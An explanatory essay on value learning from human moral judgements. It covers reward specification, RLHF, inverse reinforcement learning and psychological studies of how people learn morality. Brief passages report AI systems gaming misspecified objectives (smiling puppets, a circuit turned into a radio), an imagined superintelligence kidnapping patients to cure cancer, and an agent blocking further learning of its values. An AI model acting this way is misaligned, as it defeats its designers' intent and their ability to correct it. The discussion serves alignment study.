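# Learning values from human moral judgements, and the limits of reward and inference

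## What value learning is and where moral judgements come in

Value learning means building an agent that learns what people value from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The agent may be a robot, a program that allocates loans or hospital beds, or a language model like those behind chatbots. The evidence can be nearly anything people do or say, including moral judgements, which are verdicts that an act, rule, outcome or character is right, wrong, permissible, good or bad. These judgements seem to be the most direct evidence of people's values. Whether a machine can learn those values from them is partly a question of engineering and partly one of psychology, because quite different mental processes can produce the same verdict.

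### Rewards and policies

Designers often give an artificial agent its goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives the numbers and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, summarise reinforcement learning as discovering actions that succeed and repeating them.

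Suppose a kitchen robot has six glasses to put away. Its designer gives it 1 point for each intact glass in the cupboard and, to save time, subtracts 0.3 for each trip. If the robot carries all six at once, it always drops one and scores 5 minus 0.3, or 4.7. If it carries them one at a time, it breaks none but scores 6 minus 1.8, or 4.2. Reinforcement learning will therefore teach the robot to make one trip and break a glass. The designer minds a broken glass much more than the loss of one point, because somebody has to sweep the floor and may cut a hand, but didn't include this in the scoring rule.

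### Why designers would have an agent learn values

The designer could add a penalty for breakage, which may be enough in a kitchen. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such repairs fail when the agent is very capable and the goal is broad. He imagines a system far more capable than any person that is told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects are all compatible with that goal as written. An optimiser will often push a variable left out of its goal to an extreme if doing so slightly improves a variable included in the goal.

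Changing the objective to rule out one bad solution tends to lead the system to another. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, then having a more powerful system maximise recognised happiness. Soares points out that the easiest way to do so is to manufacture vast numbers of small smiling puppets, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers insist on real humans, the system could drug them. If they forbid drugs, it could stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Simple optimisers already find solutions that nobody had thought to rule out. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio and picked up an oscillation from machines nearby.

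Part of this argument is dated, because a current language model can explain that a cancer researcher does not want kidnapped patients. Conveying the intended meaning is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2015. But Soares made another point that applies even if the machine understands what its designer intended. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. The designer has to make the machine both understand the intention and be motivated by it.

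Explicit moral rules have related problems. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) acknowledge that a regulator can read a rule and check whether a machine obeyed it, which is a real advantage. Their example of the difficulty is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Nobody has managed to define "harm" for a machine that works in open-ended surroundings. Rules also miss preferences that people hold but can't state, and they can conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues are in danger, because a step in either direction would bring it closer to breaking one law or another.

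Soares observes that nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but programs can recognise cats because engineers build systems that learn from labelled examples. Value learning takes the same indirect approach to goals, which nobody can write down either. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens it to the way children acquire values as they develop.

The proposal goes back to Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning*, Dewey objected to plain reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises reward can stop pursuing the goal that the reward stood for. He proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability. A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories, as a reward function scores steps. The agent updates the probabilities on new evidence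 and takes the action with the highest average score across the pool, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the kitchen robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, its owner minds a breakage no more than the lost point. In the second, each breakage takes away another 2 points. One big trip is worth 4.7 points under the first hypothesis and 2.7 under the second, an average of 3.7, while six small trips are worth 4.2 under both. The uncertain robot therefore makes six small trips. If it could learn which hypothesis was true before choosing, it would make one big trip in the first case and six small trips in the second, averaging 4.45 points. Asking the owner is therefore worthwhile if doing so loses less than a quarter of a point.

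A value learner can learn the wrong thing from its examples. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees but failed on new photographs. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. In the same way, a value learner trained on examples of happy and suffering people might come to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy, because the examples included no smiling puppet labelled "worthless". An agent that already acts on partly learned values could also serve those values better by blocking further learning. Armstrong studies a version of this problem and describes an agent that avoids it by being indifferent to how its values will change.

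A more basic doubt is whether learning from data removes the need for specification. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) considers the most demanding form of the project, in which an AI system learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function good enough for the system to serve people's interests better than they do themselves. A reader objected that pointing the system at data is itself a hard specification problem, because somebody must still tell the machine what counts as the human and how to interpret contradictory behaviour. Shah largely agreed, and thought the ambitious version was probably the wrong goal. The objection doesn't undermine the case against writing values down by hand, but it does mean that designers must still make some judgements about values when a system learns from data.

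### Two routes from people to a reward

Engineers have two main ways to derive a reward from people. One is reward-based value learning, which turns human evaluations into a reward and trains an agent to score highly on it. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of the agent's outputs and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving higher numbers to the outputs they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to produce outputs that get high numbers. In the kitchen example, the owner would watch two recordings and choose the one without the crash. After enough comparisons, the reward model would give lower numbers to any run with broken glass in it, even though nobody had written a penalty for breaking glass.

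In inference-based value learning, a system observes behaviour or judgements and infers the values that best explain them. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose the robot watches its owner put the glasses away one at a time. If the owner scores glasses and trips as the designer did and knows what he is doing, he must count a breakage as more than half a point worse than the loss of the glass alone, or he would have made one trip.

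The robot can conclude no more than that, because an extra penalty of 0.6 would produce exactly the behaviour it saw, and so would one of 600. The two would lead to very different behaviour if the robot had to choose between a glass and the cat. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. They suggested picking the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, which gives a definite answer but doesn't guarantee that it is the owner's. Mathematicians have since proved results about how far additional evidence can narrow the set.

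### Three kinds of evidence

The owner's habits, the owner's choices between recordings, and moral judgements are three different kinds of evidence. Behaviour shows what a person chose from the options in front of her, with the knowledge and self-control she had at the time. A rating compares an agent's outputs and combines accuracy, tone, length and decency into one verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some behavioural economists doubt whether preferences exist at all, and treat them as an indirect measure of psychological dispositions, perceived norms, duties and legal constraints. A moral judgement can concern anyone's conduct, real or invented, including the speaker's own, and the speaker usually gives up very little by making it.

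A woman promises to help a friend move house on Saturday but stays in bed. Last month she said it was wrong of a colleague to break a promise, and on Sunday she says the same about herself. She then asks a chatbot to write a message to her friend. It offers two, one that frankly apologises and one that invents a stomach bug, and she rates the second higher. From her behaviour, a learner would conclude that she values sleep above keeping her word. Her rating suggests that a smooth lie is better than an awkward truth, and her moral judgement suggests that people should keep their promises.

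Several accounts fit this. She may value keeping promises but have failed to keep this one out of weakness. She may care mainly that other people keep theirs. Or the promise may matter to her, but less than the sleep, in which case her judgement and her conduct are both sincere but neither fully reflects her values. Watching her sleep through more Saturdays would not decide between these accounts. The learner needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce the behaviour or judgements it observes, and each account corresponds to a different model.

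Trusting people's moral judgements over their conduct assumes that they know what is right even when they act badly, which may be wrong. Shah discussed a closely related assumption with a reader, which treats anything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most assumptions but still an assumption, since people can be wrong about that too.

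### How current language models acquire values

Most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies easily to a language model. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the situation, the next word or word-fragment as the action, and the model as the policy. Only the reward is missing, because a conversation has no equivalent of winning a game. The reward therefore has to come from people in some form.

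Most of what a model learns comes from human text, which is full of people acting, excusing themselves and condemning one another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, describes training on public internet material, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by further training towards values the company has written down. Paid workers also choose between responses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) explains that developers usually train the model to imitate expert demonstrations, and use preference judgements or automatic checks of correct answers as rewards. The paper's method instead infers an explicit reward from the demonstrations by learning which features distinguish an expert's responses from the model's.

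Written principles have returned by this route, in a different role from Asimov's laws. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that Claude uses the company's statement of values to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses, which then serve as training data. An earlier version of the statement listed standalone principles. The current one gives reasons, which Anthropic expects will help the model handle unforeseen cases, and keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document as a target to train towards and test against, and concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. OpenAI thinks more intelligent models will still need such documents, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make where people disagree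 about ethics.

A principle such as "avoid harm" guides a language model only because the model has already learned from people how they use the word "harm". So even specifying values in written principles depends on human moral judgement, and whatever is puzzling about that judgement is also puzzling about this approach.

### Two trolley cases, and what they leave open

Two invented cases show how puzzling moral judgements can be. They grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson from 1967 onwards. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge above the track, next to a stranger large enough to stop the trolley. Pushing the stranger off will kill him and save the five. Most people judge it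 permissible to throw the switch and wrong to push the man, though either act kills one person and saves five.

A machine that inferred "fewer deaths are better" from the switch verdict would push the man, and one that inferred "never kill" from the footbridge verdict would leave the switch alone. Many other hypotheses fit both verdicts. People may object to using someone as a means, they may feel an aversion to pushing a person that they don't feel to throwing a switch, or they may ask what everyone involved could have agreed to. These hypotheses predict different verdicts on new cases, so a learner that picked the wrong one could match every verdict in its training data and still get later cases wrong.

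Which hypothesis is right depends first on how people learn morality. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) asks how people form a general theory of whose interests count, and how much, from sparse, noisy observations of what others do and judge. People may also learn from consequences, either by remembering how an action has turned out on average (model-free learning) or by predicting what it will cause (model-based learning).

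Moral judgements may come from one process or several. If a single process produces both trolley verdicts, a learner can look for one set of values that explains both. But if the verdict on pushing comes from an aversion and the verdict on the switch comes from counting lives, fitting one set of values to both may produce values that nobody holds.

Another question is how much of what people value an agent can recover from their moral judgements, however they reached them. The agent could try to do this by turning the judgements into a reward or by inferring what led people to make them.

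## How people learn morality from consequences

From early childhood, people see the consequences of their own and other people's actions. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, start from reinforcement learning and explain moral judgements partly as a product of that experience. Both propose that people have more than one system for valuing actions, and that a moral judgement combines what each system favours.

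### Valuing outcomes and valuing actions

Cushman distinguishes two processes in moral judgement by what they attach value to. One values outcomes, such as five people being alive, and the other values actions, such as pushing. An earlier two-process theory of the trolley cases held that emotion makes people refuse to push the man off the footbridge and reasoning makes them willing to throw the switch. Cushman thinks this division is in the wrong place, because someone who reasons that five lives are worth more than one must also care about those lives to act on that reasoning. The recoil from pushing also requires a good deal of information processing, since it depends on details such as whether the agent uses his own bodily force.

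Reinforcement learning has an algorithm for each. A model-based learner builds up a picture of what leads to what, predicts the results of each option and picks the option with the best ones. This is flexible but expensive, since the number of possible futures grows quickly. A model-free learner makes no predictions about what will happen. It stores one number for each action in each situation and corrects the number after every result:

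new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct.

Suppose that each time a girl at nursery pushes another child at the top of the slide, the child cries and an adult scolds the girl, which together are worth −10 to her. She starts with no view of pushing, so its value is 0, and her learning rate is 0.2. The first push takes the value to 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0), or −2. The second takes it to −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2), or −3.6, and the third to −3.6 + 0.2 × (−10 + 3.6), or −4.88. She doesn't need to remember any of the three pushes, because this one number summarizes them.

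Then the children invent a game in which whoever is at the top of the slide wants a push. Now a push makes everybody laugh, which is worth +5. A model-based learner who has heard the rules predicts the laughter and values a push at +5 before trying one. A model-free learner updates the value of a push only after trying one and experiencing the result.

| Push | Result | Model-free value afterwards | Model-based value afterwards |
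|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −2.00 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −3.60 | −10 |
| 3 | −10 | −4.88 | −10 |
| 4 (new game) | +5 | −2.90 | +5 |
| 5 | +5 | −1.32 | +5 |
| 6 | +5 | −0.06 | +5 |
| 7 | +5 | +0.95 | +5 |

The model-free value becomes positive only after four good results from pushing. If she relied on that value alone, she would avoid pushing, so she would get no new results and never stop disliking it.

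Rats show the same lag. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants the food, and then put it back beside the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing anyway, and under others it stops, which suggests that rats have both kinds of learning.

Results often arrive long after the action that caused them. Model-free learning deals with this by treating a valued action as if it were itself a reward. If action D brings a reward, action C becomes valuable because it leads to D, and then B because it leads to C. A person can therefore feel strongly about B without knowing why. Cushman thinks this helps to explain why people condemn some acts that hurt nobody, such as eating a dead family pet, and then search for a harm to justify the verdict. The verdict comes from a value attached to the action, but people defend it by pointing to outcomes.

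Model-free values depend on the situation. Swinging a hammer at a nail and at a shin are nearly the same movement, but people learn opposite values for them. If the girl came to treat the game as a different situation from ordinary play, she would learn the value of pushing in it separately and still dislike pushing outside the game.

### Three systems and one judgement

Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system, in which a cue triggers a tendency to approach or withdraw, regardless of what the action would achieve. People can learn which cues to fear, but the response itself is fixed. People usually respond to the prospect of something horrible by holding still. This is often sensible when some actions might be dangerous, and in the footbridge dilemma it favours not pushing the man.

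She likens the three systems to experts who each vote for an action. The models she draws on add up the three values, and the total determines how likely the person is to act. As an example, she compares the footbridge case with a variant in which a switch opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track. In both cases his body stops the trolley and the same people live and die, but people approve of using the trapdoor more often than of pushing him.

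Invented numbers show how a person could judge a push and a switch-operated trapdoor differently. Suppose counting lives gives acting a value of +4 in both cases. Pushing people has a bad history, which adds −3, while flipping switches has no particular history and adds 0. The expected screams and close-up injury add −2 for the push and −1 for the trapdoor. The totals are −1 for the push and +3 for the trapdoor. If the probability of approving is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × total)), the person would approve of the push about 38% of the time and the trapdoor about 82%. The difference comes from the two systems that don't count lives.

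Hardly anyone has pushed a man off a bridge, so people must learn their aversion to it from other experiences. Most people pushed other children when they were small, and Cushman suggests that the value may be attached to the general action of "pushing a person". People also learn from watching others, from films and from being told. Crockett adds that the model-based system could train the model-free one by running through imagined cases, which would let a habitual aversion adjust to new facts without the person having to push anyone.

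If people's aversion to an action comes from the harm it usually causes, an unusual way of doing the same harm should seem less bad. Cushman predicted that people would judge pushing someone with the hands to be worse than pushing with the buttocks, even with equal contact and force. This prediction is useful because a theory based on bodily force alone would predict no difference.

The same reasoning may explain why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. Brain circuits that learn from reward and punishment mostly promote or inhibit particular actions. When an action brings punishment, the learner stores a bad value for that action but little about doing nothing. An omission therefore triggers no aversion by itself, and a person has to think through its results to see how bad it is.

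### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Physical contact explains only part of the difference in how people judge the trolley cases. On the footbridge, the man's death is a means, because his body has to stop the trolley. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Cushman cites research that attributes about half the gap between the two verdicts to this distinction. The distinction still affects people's verdicts when both versions use a switch, so a learned dislike of pushing cannot account for its effect.

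He proposes that people attach model-free values to steps in a plan as well as to movements. A person making coffee sets the subgoal of getting milk, and she comes to value choosing it because it has worked before. Using the man to stop the trolley requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to distress and punishment. Diverting a trolley requires only the subgoal "divert the trolley", which hasn't usually had those results. The agent foresees a death in both cases, but he has to aim at it only in the first.

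Crockett's explanation uses Pavlovian responses instead. People plan by searching a tree of possible events, and they tend to cut the search short when they reach something awful. The effect of this pruning depends on where the awful event is in the tree. Suppose saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of the first bad event and everything that depends on it. In the switch case, the death is on its own branch, so only the death loses half its weight and throwing the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue depends on the death, so both lose half their weight and opening the trapdoor is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Without pruning, both actions would be worth 4.

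The two explanations lead to different predictions about people with unusual experience. A surgeon, for example, has often cut people open as a means to something good. If Cushman is right, that history should weaken her aversion to using harm as a means, at least in situations like those at work. On Crockett's account, the order of events matters more than her history.

Neither 2013 paper reported a new experiment. Crockett showed that the theory fits earlier findings that stress and serotonin-enhancing drugs make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while damage to the medial prefrontal cortex makes people more willing. These findings support the theory, but most also fit the older theory that separates emotion from reasoning, so they don't establish which theory is right.

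Cushman acknowledged two cases that his account doesn't fit. The aversion to incest between siblings attaches to the action, but evidence suggests that much of it is innate rather than learned from reward and punishment. People also follow explicit rules that they learned in words, such as not eating pork. These rules are about actions, but people apply them through deliberate thought, which the theory associates with outcomes. Cushman suggested that people may have a model-free value for the mental act of applying a rule. This is possible, but it extends the theory well beyond cases like the girl on the slide.

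### An aversion to harmless violence

If actions carry values of their own, people should dislike performing a violent act even when they know that nobody will get hurt. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012) by asking people to perform pretend acts of violence. The experimenter told the participants, 108 adults, that everything was pretend and that no harm would occur. One group smashed a hammer onto the experimenter's fake shin (a plastic pipe under a trouser leg), brought a rock down on a rubber hand, fired a heavy replica gun into his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and hit a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail and cutting a cardboard loaf.

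The researchers measured blood vessel resistance, which rises when people feel threatened. As people thought about what was coming, resistance rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do something harmless. Concern for the victim can't easily explain this, because a person who pictured the victim's pain should have reacted about as strongly to watching as to doing. The gap appeared before the first action, so it didn't depend on how earlier ones had gone.

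The researchers lost the physiological data of 33 people to faulty equipment, mistakes and implausible readings. Participants who performed the violence also reported no more unpleasant feeling than those who watched it, so the two groups differed only in how their blood vessels responded. Embarrassment at mock-stabbing a stranger, which slicing a cardboard loaf wouldn't cause, may have added to the reaction. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that people mind only the harm they expect.

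The study gives weaker evidence about moral judgement. People with stronger reactions were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several in five dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people), but the correlation was at least as large among those who had only watched. A companion study recruited another 108 people and found a similar correlation, among the 51 with usable data for this comparison, when the stressful task was counting backwards in sevens. Both results could simply mean that people who react strongly to any threat are more cautious about sacrificing someone. Cushman describes later work that separates these possibilities better. Participants rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, and how upset they would be to see a footballer break his leg. Their ratings of the stabbing strongly predicted their objections to sacrificing one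 person for many, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Their ratings of the footballer's injury predicted those objections weakly or not at all.

### Learning to avoid hurting a stranger

Unlike these experiments, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) observed people as they learned. They played a game in which wrong choices led to moderately painful electric shocks, for themselves in some rounds and for a stranger in others. Player and stranger had only waved at each other around a door, wearing gloves to hide their identity, and each knew that 10% of the accumulated shocks would be delivered at the end.

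Each turn had two steps. The player first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one of two coloured zones about 70% of the time and to the other zone otherwise. In the zone, the player chose again and saw whether that choice led to a shock. The chances of a shock in each zone changed gradually, so the player always had something to learn.

The informative turns were those where the first choice led to the unusual zone. Suppose picture A normally leads to blue, but this time it leads to yellow and the player gets a shock. A model-free learner switches to B because A ended badly. A model-based learner chooses A again, because the shock came in yellow and B usually leads there. Over many turns, the pattern of staying and switching shows how much a player relies on each kind of learning.

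The researchers analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people and found both model-based and model-free learning. They estimated a weight from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), which averaged 0.55 when players were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. The difference came from turns that followed a shock. After hurting the stranger, players were quicker to abandon the choice they had just made, even when the unusual zone had led to the shock.

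Lockwood and colleagues found some evidence that players weren't simply making less effort for someone else. Players took just as long over the stranger's turns, and they behaved the same way for both recipients after a turn without a shock. A simulation showed that purely model-free and purely model-based players would collect about the same number of shocks, so the change in approach didn't lead to more shocks for the stranger. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out the effort explanation completely, and a shift of a tenth in 36 people is modest. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026), a later experiment by another team, used rewards instead of shocks with 92 people. It also found a shift away from model-based decisions, though the shift varied with how much people cared about others.

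The links to moral judgement were mixed. People who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when protecting the stranger (a correlation of 0.37). The players had also rated the wrongness of 23 violent acts, some unpleasant to perform and others causing great suffering. Those who showed more signs of model-free learning tended to judge the acts by the victim's suffering, whereas the 2013 theory predicts that they would judge them by how unpleasant they are to perform. Lockwood and colleagues reply that a model-free learner in this game responds to the latest result, so a sensitivity to harm would show up in both measures. That is plausible, but it also means the game measures something different from a settled aversion, because the values in the game changed on almost every turn, and a value built up since childhood would hardly change after one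 bad result.

### Learning when to follow a rule

The girl on the slide learns about pushing, but she might also learn something more general, such as that rules usually exist for a reason, or that they sometimes do more harm than good. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this more general learning in four experiments with 2,328 people. Cost-benefit reasoning here means choosing the option whose most obvious expected results are best, even if it breaks a moral rule. Because nobody foresees everything, this can backfire, and even a person who cares only about results may do better by following the rule.

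Participants faced a series of 13 dilemmas adapted from real events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man has frozen on the rope ladder, blocking everyone below him. Pushing him off will probably kill him and let the others climb out. Each time, participants chose what to do, read what happened next and rated how good or bad the outcome was.

The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance. For half the participants, the cost-benefit option always turned out well. If they pushed the man, the others escaped, and if they didn't, everyone below drowned. For the other half, following the rule turned out well. If they left the man alone, he soon stumbled off by himself and the others got out. If they pushed him, his foot caught and he took the ladder down with him.

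The 387 people in the first experiment shifted toward whichever approach had been working. The share choosing cost-benefit reasoning rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when that approach succeeded, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when following rules succeeded. The other three experiments showed similar learning.

Those figures alone don't show what people had learned. In eight of the dilemmas, taking the proposed action, such as pushing the man, meant following cost-benefit reasoning. In the other five, it meant following the moral rule. One of these five was whether a vet who experiments on animals to develop vaccines should quit. Quitting would follow the rule against killing animals, while staying would follow cost-benefit reasoning, because the vaccines could save many more animals than the research harms. By including both kinds of dilemma, Maier and colleagues could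 distinguish learning about strategies from learning about actions.

Suppose a participant pushes the man off the ladder, everyone drowns, and she rates the result −80 on a scale from −100 to +100. The model divides the rating by 100 and applies the same update as before. With starting values of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the new value is 0 + 0.2 × (−0.8 − 0), or −0.16. The strategy model assigns this value to cost-benefit reasoning, while the action model assigns it to the choice to act.

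Now she reads about the vet. If she is a strategy learner, she trusts cost-benefit reasoning less and leans towards quitting, but if she is an action learner, she has become warier of acting and leans towards staying. The researchers turned values into choices with a rule like the one in the trolley example, and estimated its sensitivity for each person. With a sensitivity of 2, she has about a 58% chance of quitting as a strategy learner and about a 42% chance as an action learner.

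Unlike in the model-free version just described, in the model-based version the learner keeps a tally of how often each strategy, or each kind of action, has led to a good result. If the tally for cost-benefit reasoning starts at two good results and two bad ones, one more bad result lowers the estimated chance of success from one half to two fifths.

The researchers fitted these models, along with versions that learned nothing, to each participant's choices in the last three experiments. When cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes, the strategy learning model fitted best for 86% to 93% of participants. When following moral rules led to good outcomes, it fitted best for only 28% to 42%, and action learning fitted most of the others better. Maier and colleagues think this is probably because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules. Someone who learns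 that refusing to kill leads to good outcomes has learned nothing about whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. None of the models represents learning about one rule at a time, so some of the participants who seemed to be action learners may have been doing that.

### From invented ferries to real donations

The learning affected more than the 13 dilemmas. Afterwards, people for whom cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded agreed more with questionnaire statements in favour of harming some people for the sake of others. The difference was about half a standard deviation in the first experiment and similar in the next two. Psychologists usually treat these answers as a stable trait, but a session of roughly half an hour changed them.

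A machine that surveyed the two groups would record different moral attitudes, even though people were assigned to the groups at random. It might infer that the groups had different values, when they could equally well want the same things, such as fewer people drowning, and have learned different lessons about how to achieve them.

The 380 participants in the second experiment also made a real choice, dividing £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. The group that had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, and the other group gave it £86.73. The difference was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. The third experiment, with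 834 people and three pairs of charities, found no reliable difference across all participants.

It did find one among participants whose choices showed strong evidence of strategy learning, and so did the fourth experiment, with 727 people. In that experiment, the donation task appeared to be a separate study by researchers at another university, and people took it about two hours later on average, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. But the researchers identified strategy learners by what people did after being assigned to a group. Few people qualified in the group where following rules worked, and those who did may have been unusually attached to rules from the start, which could explain part of the difference. The evidence for the change in attitudes is stronger, because in the first three experiments it appeared across whole groups formed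 at random.

Participants' moral judgements changed less than their choices. Before each decision, they rated how morally right the action would be. These ratings shifted weakly in the expected directions in the first experiment and did not change significantly in the second. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the question to be about the action itself, regardless of its consequences. If so, people can start breaking a rule because they have learned that it works, while still judging it wrong.

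It is also unclear whether strategy learning is model-based or model-free. The modelling results supported model-based learning, and participants changed their estimates of how likely each kind of choice was to turn out well. Their feelings about firing a prop gun, which the researchers used as a sign of model-free learning, did not change. But the changed estimates could also reflect model-free learning, because a person who has come to dislike an option may say that it will probably end badly. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) adapted the two-step game to a trolley-type dilemma to separate the two kinds of learning, and found evidence of both.

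The largest uncertainty concerns the results that participants read. The researchers wrote them, printed the good ones in green and the bad ones in red, and made one strategy succeed every time. Results are seldom so clear in real life. The consequences of a lie may take years to appear, or never appear, and the liar rarely finds out what would have happened if they had been honest. Most participants (83%) found the results plausible, but fewer (61%) thought they were a good guide to whether they had made the right decision. Early data from a version in which the better strategy succeeds only 70% of the time suggest that people still learn. Nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts beyond a few hours, or established which strategy works better outside the laboratory.

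## How people infer moral rules and the weight of other people's interests

Children also learn what is wrong from other people's verdicts, without having to do anything wrong themselves. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn most moral rules this way. May (2023) summarises his reasoning in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*: a rat learns to avoid a corner of its cage by getting shocks there, but a parent can tell a child the rule. May thinks people need both kinds of learning. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions, and children find out from experience that nobody minds certain white lies.

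Often an adult doesn't state a rule at all and just says "no" or "don't do that". The child then has to work out from a few examples what else the rule covers. Researchers model this as inference with Bayes' rule:

probability of a rule after the examples ∝ its probability before them × probability of those examples if the rule is in force

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner works out the right-hand side for each candidate rule and compares the results.

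### Why a few examples favour a narrow rule

Suppose a boy starts at a nursery and hears the staff tell off four children, one for knocking over a tower of blocks, one for tearing a page, one for snapping a crayon and one for pouring paint on the rug. The rule could be narrow (don't damage things) or broad (don't damage things or let them get damaged). If there are six ways of damaging things and six ways of failing to prevent damage, the narrow rule covers 6 cases and the broad one covers 12.

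If each telling-off is equally likely to concern any case the rule covers, each example has probability 1/6 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one. For four examples, the probabilities are (1/6)⁴ and (1/12)⁴, which favours the narrow rule by 2⁴, or 16, to 1. If the boy first thought the two rules equally likely, he should now be 94% confident in the narrow one. Both rules fit everything he has heard, but under the broad rule it would be an odd coincidence that nobody got into trouble for standing by.

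This is the size principle, which psychologists first used to explain how children learn what words refer to. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applied it to morality, as an alternative to two established explanations of the fine distinctions people draw between right and wrong, one based on emotion and the other on an innate moral grammar. On this account, a child can learn a rule against doing harm without learning a duty to prevent it, even though nobody has taught her the difference.

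May applies the same reasoning to harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. The results people aim at are a subset of the results they foresee, so a rule against trying to make someone cry is narrower than a rule against knowingly doing so. A learner who hears only about deliberate cruelty should favour the narrower rule. This is a third explanation of why people judge the footbridge and switch cases differently, alongside learned subgoals and the pruning of awful branches.

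### What people infer from examples

Nichols and colleagues showed people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asked which new cases broke it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, people who had seen examples of someone causing an outcome applied the rule to other ways of causing one. They didn't apply it to someone who had failed to prevent the outcome unless the examples had included such failures.

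Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example of a person intentionally causing the outcome was enough to produce this narrow reading. The size principle alone can't easily explain that, because one example in the nursery favours the narrow rule only 2 to 1. People seem to already expect rules to be act-based, meaning that the rules forbid producing an outcome but not allowing it.

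Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation because most of the rules they come across are act-based, though it could also be innate. They use the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what rules are generally like. If nine in ten of the rules a child has learned so far are act-based, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will be too, and one example raises the odds to 18 to 1.

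They tested this by teaching people several rules before introducing a new one. People who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing it than people who had learned three act-based rules. Learning three rules against allowing an outcome had more effect than learning one. In the last study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents. These results show that a few examples can change what people expect of rules. They fit well with the idea that people learn these expectations, although evidence could also change an innate expectation.

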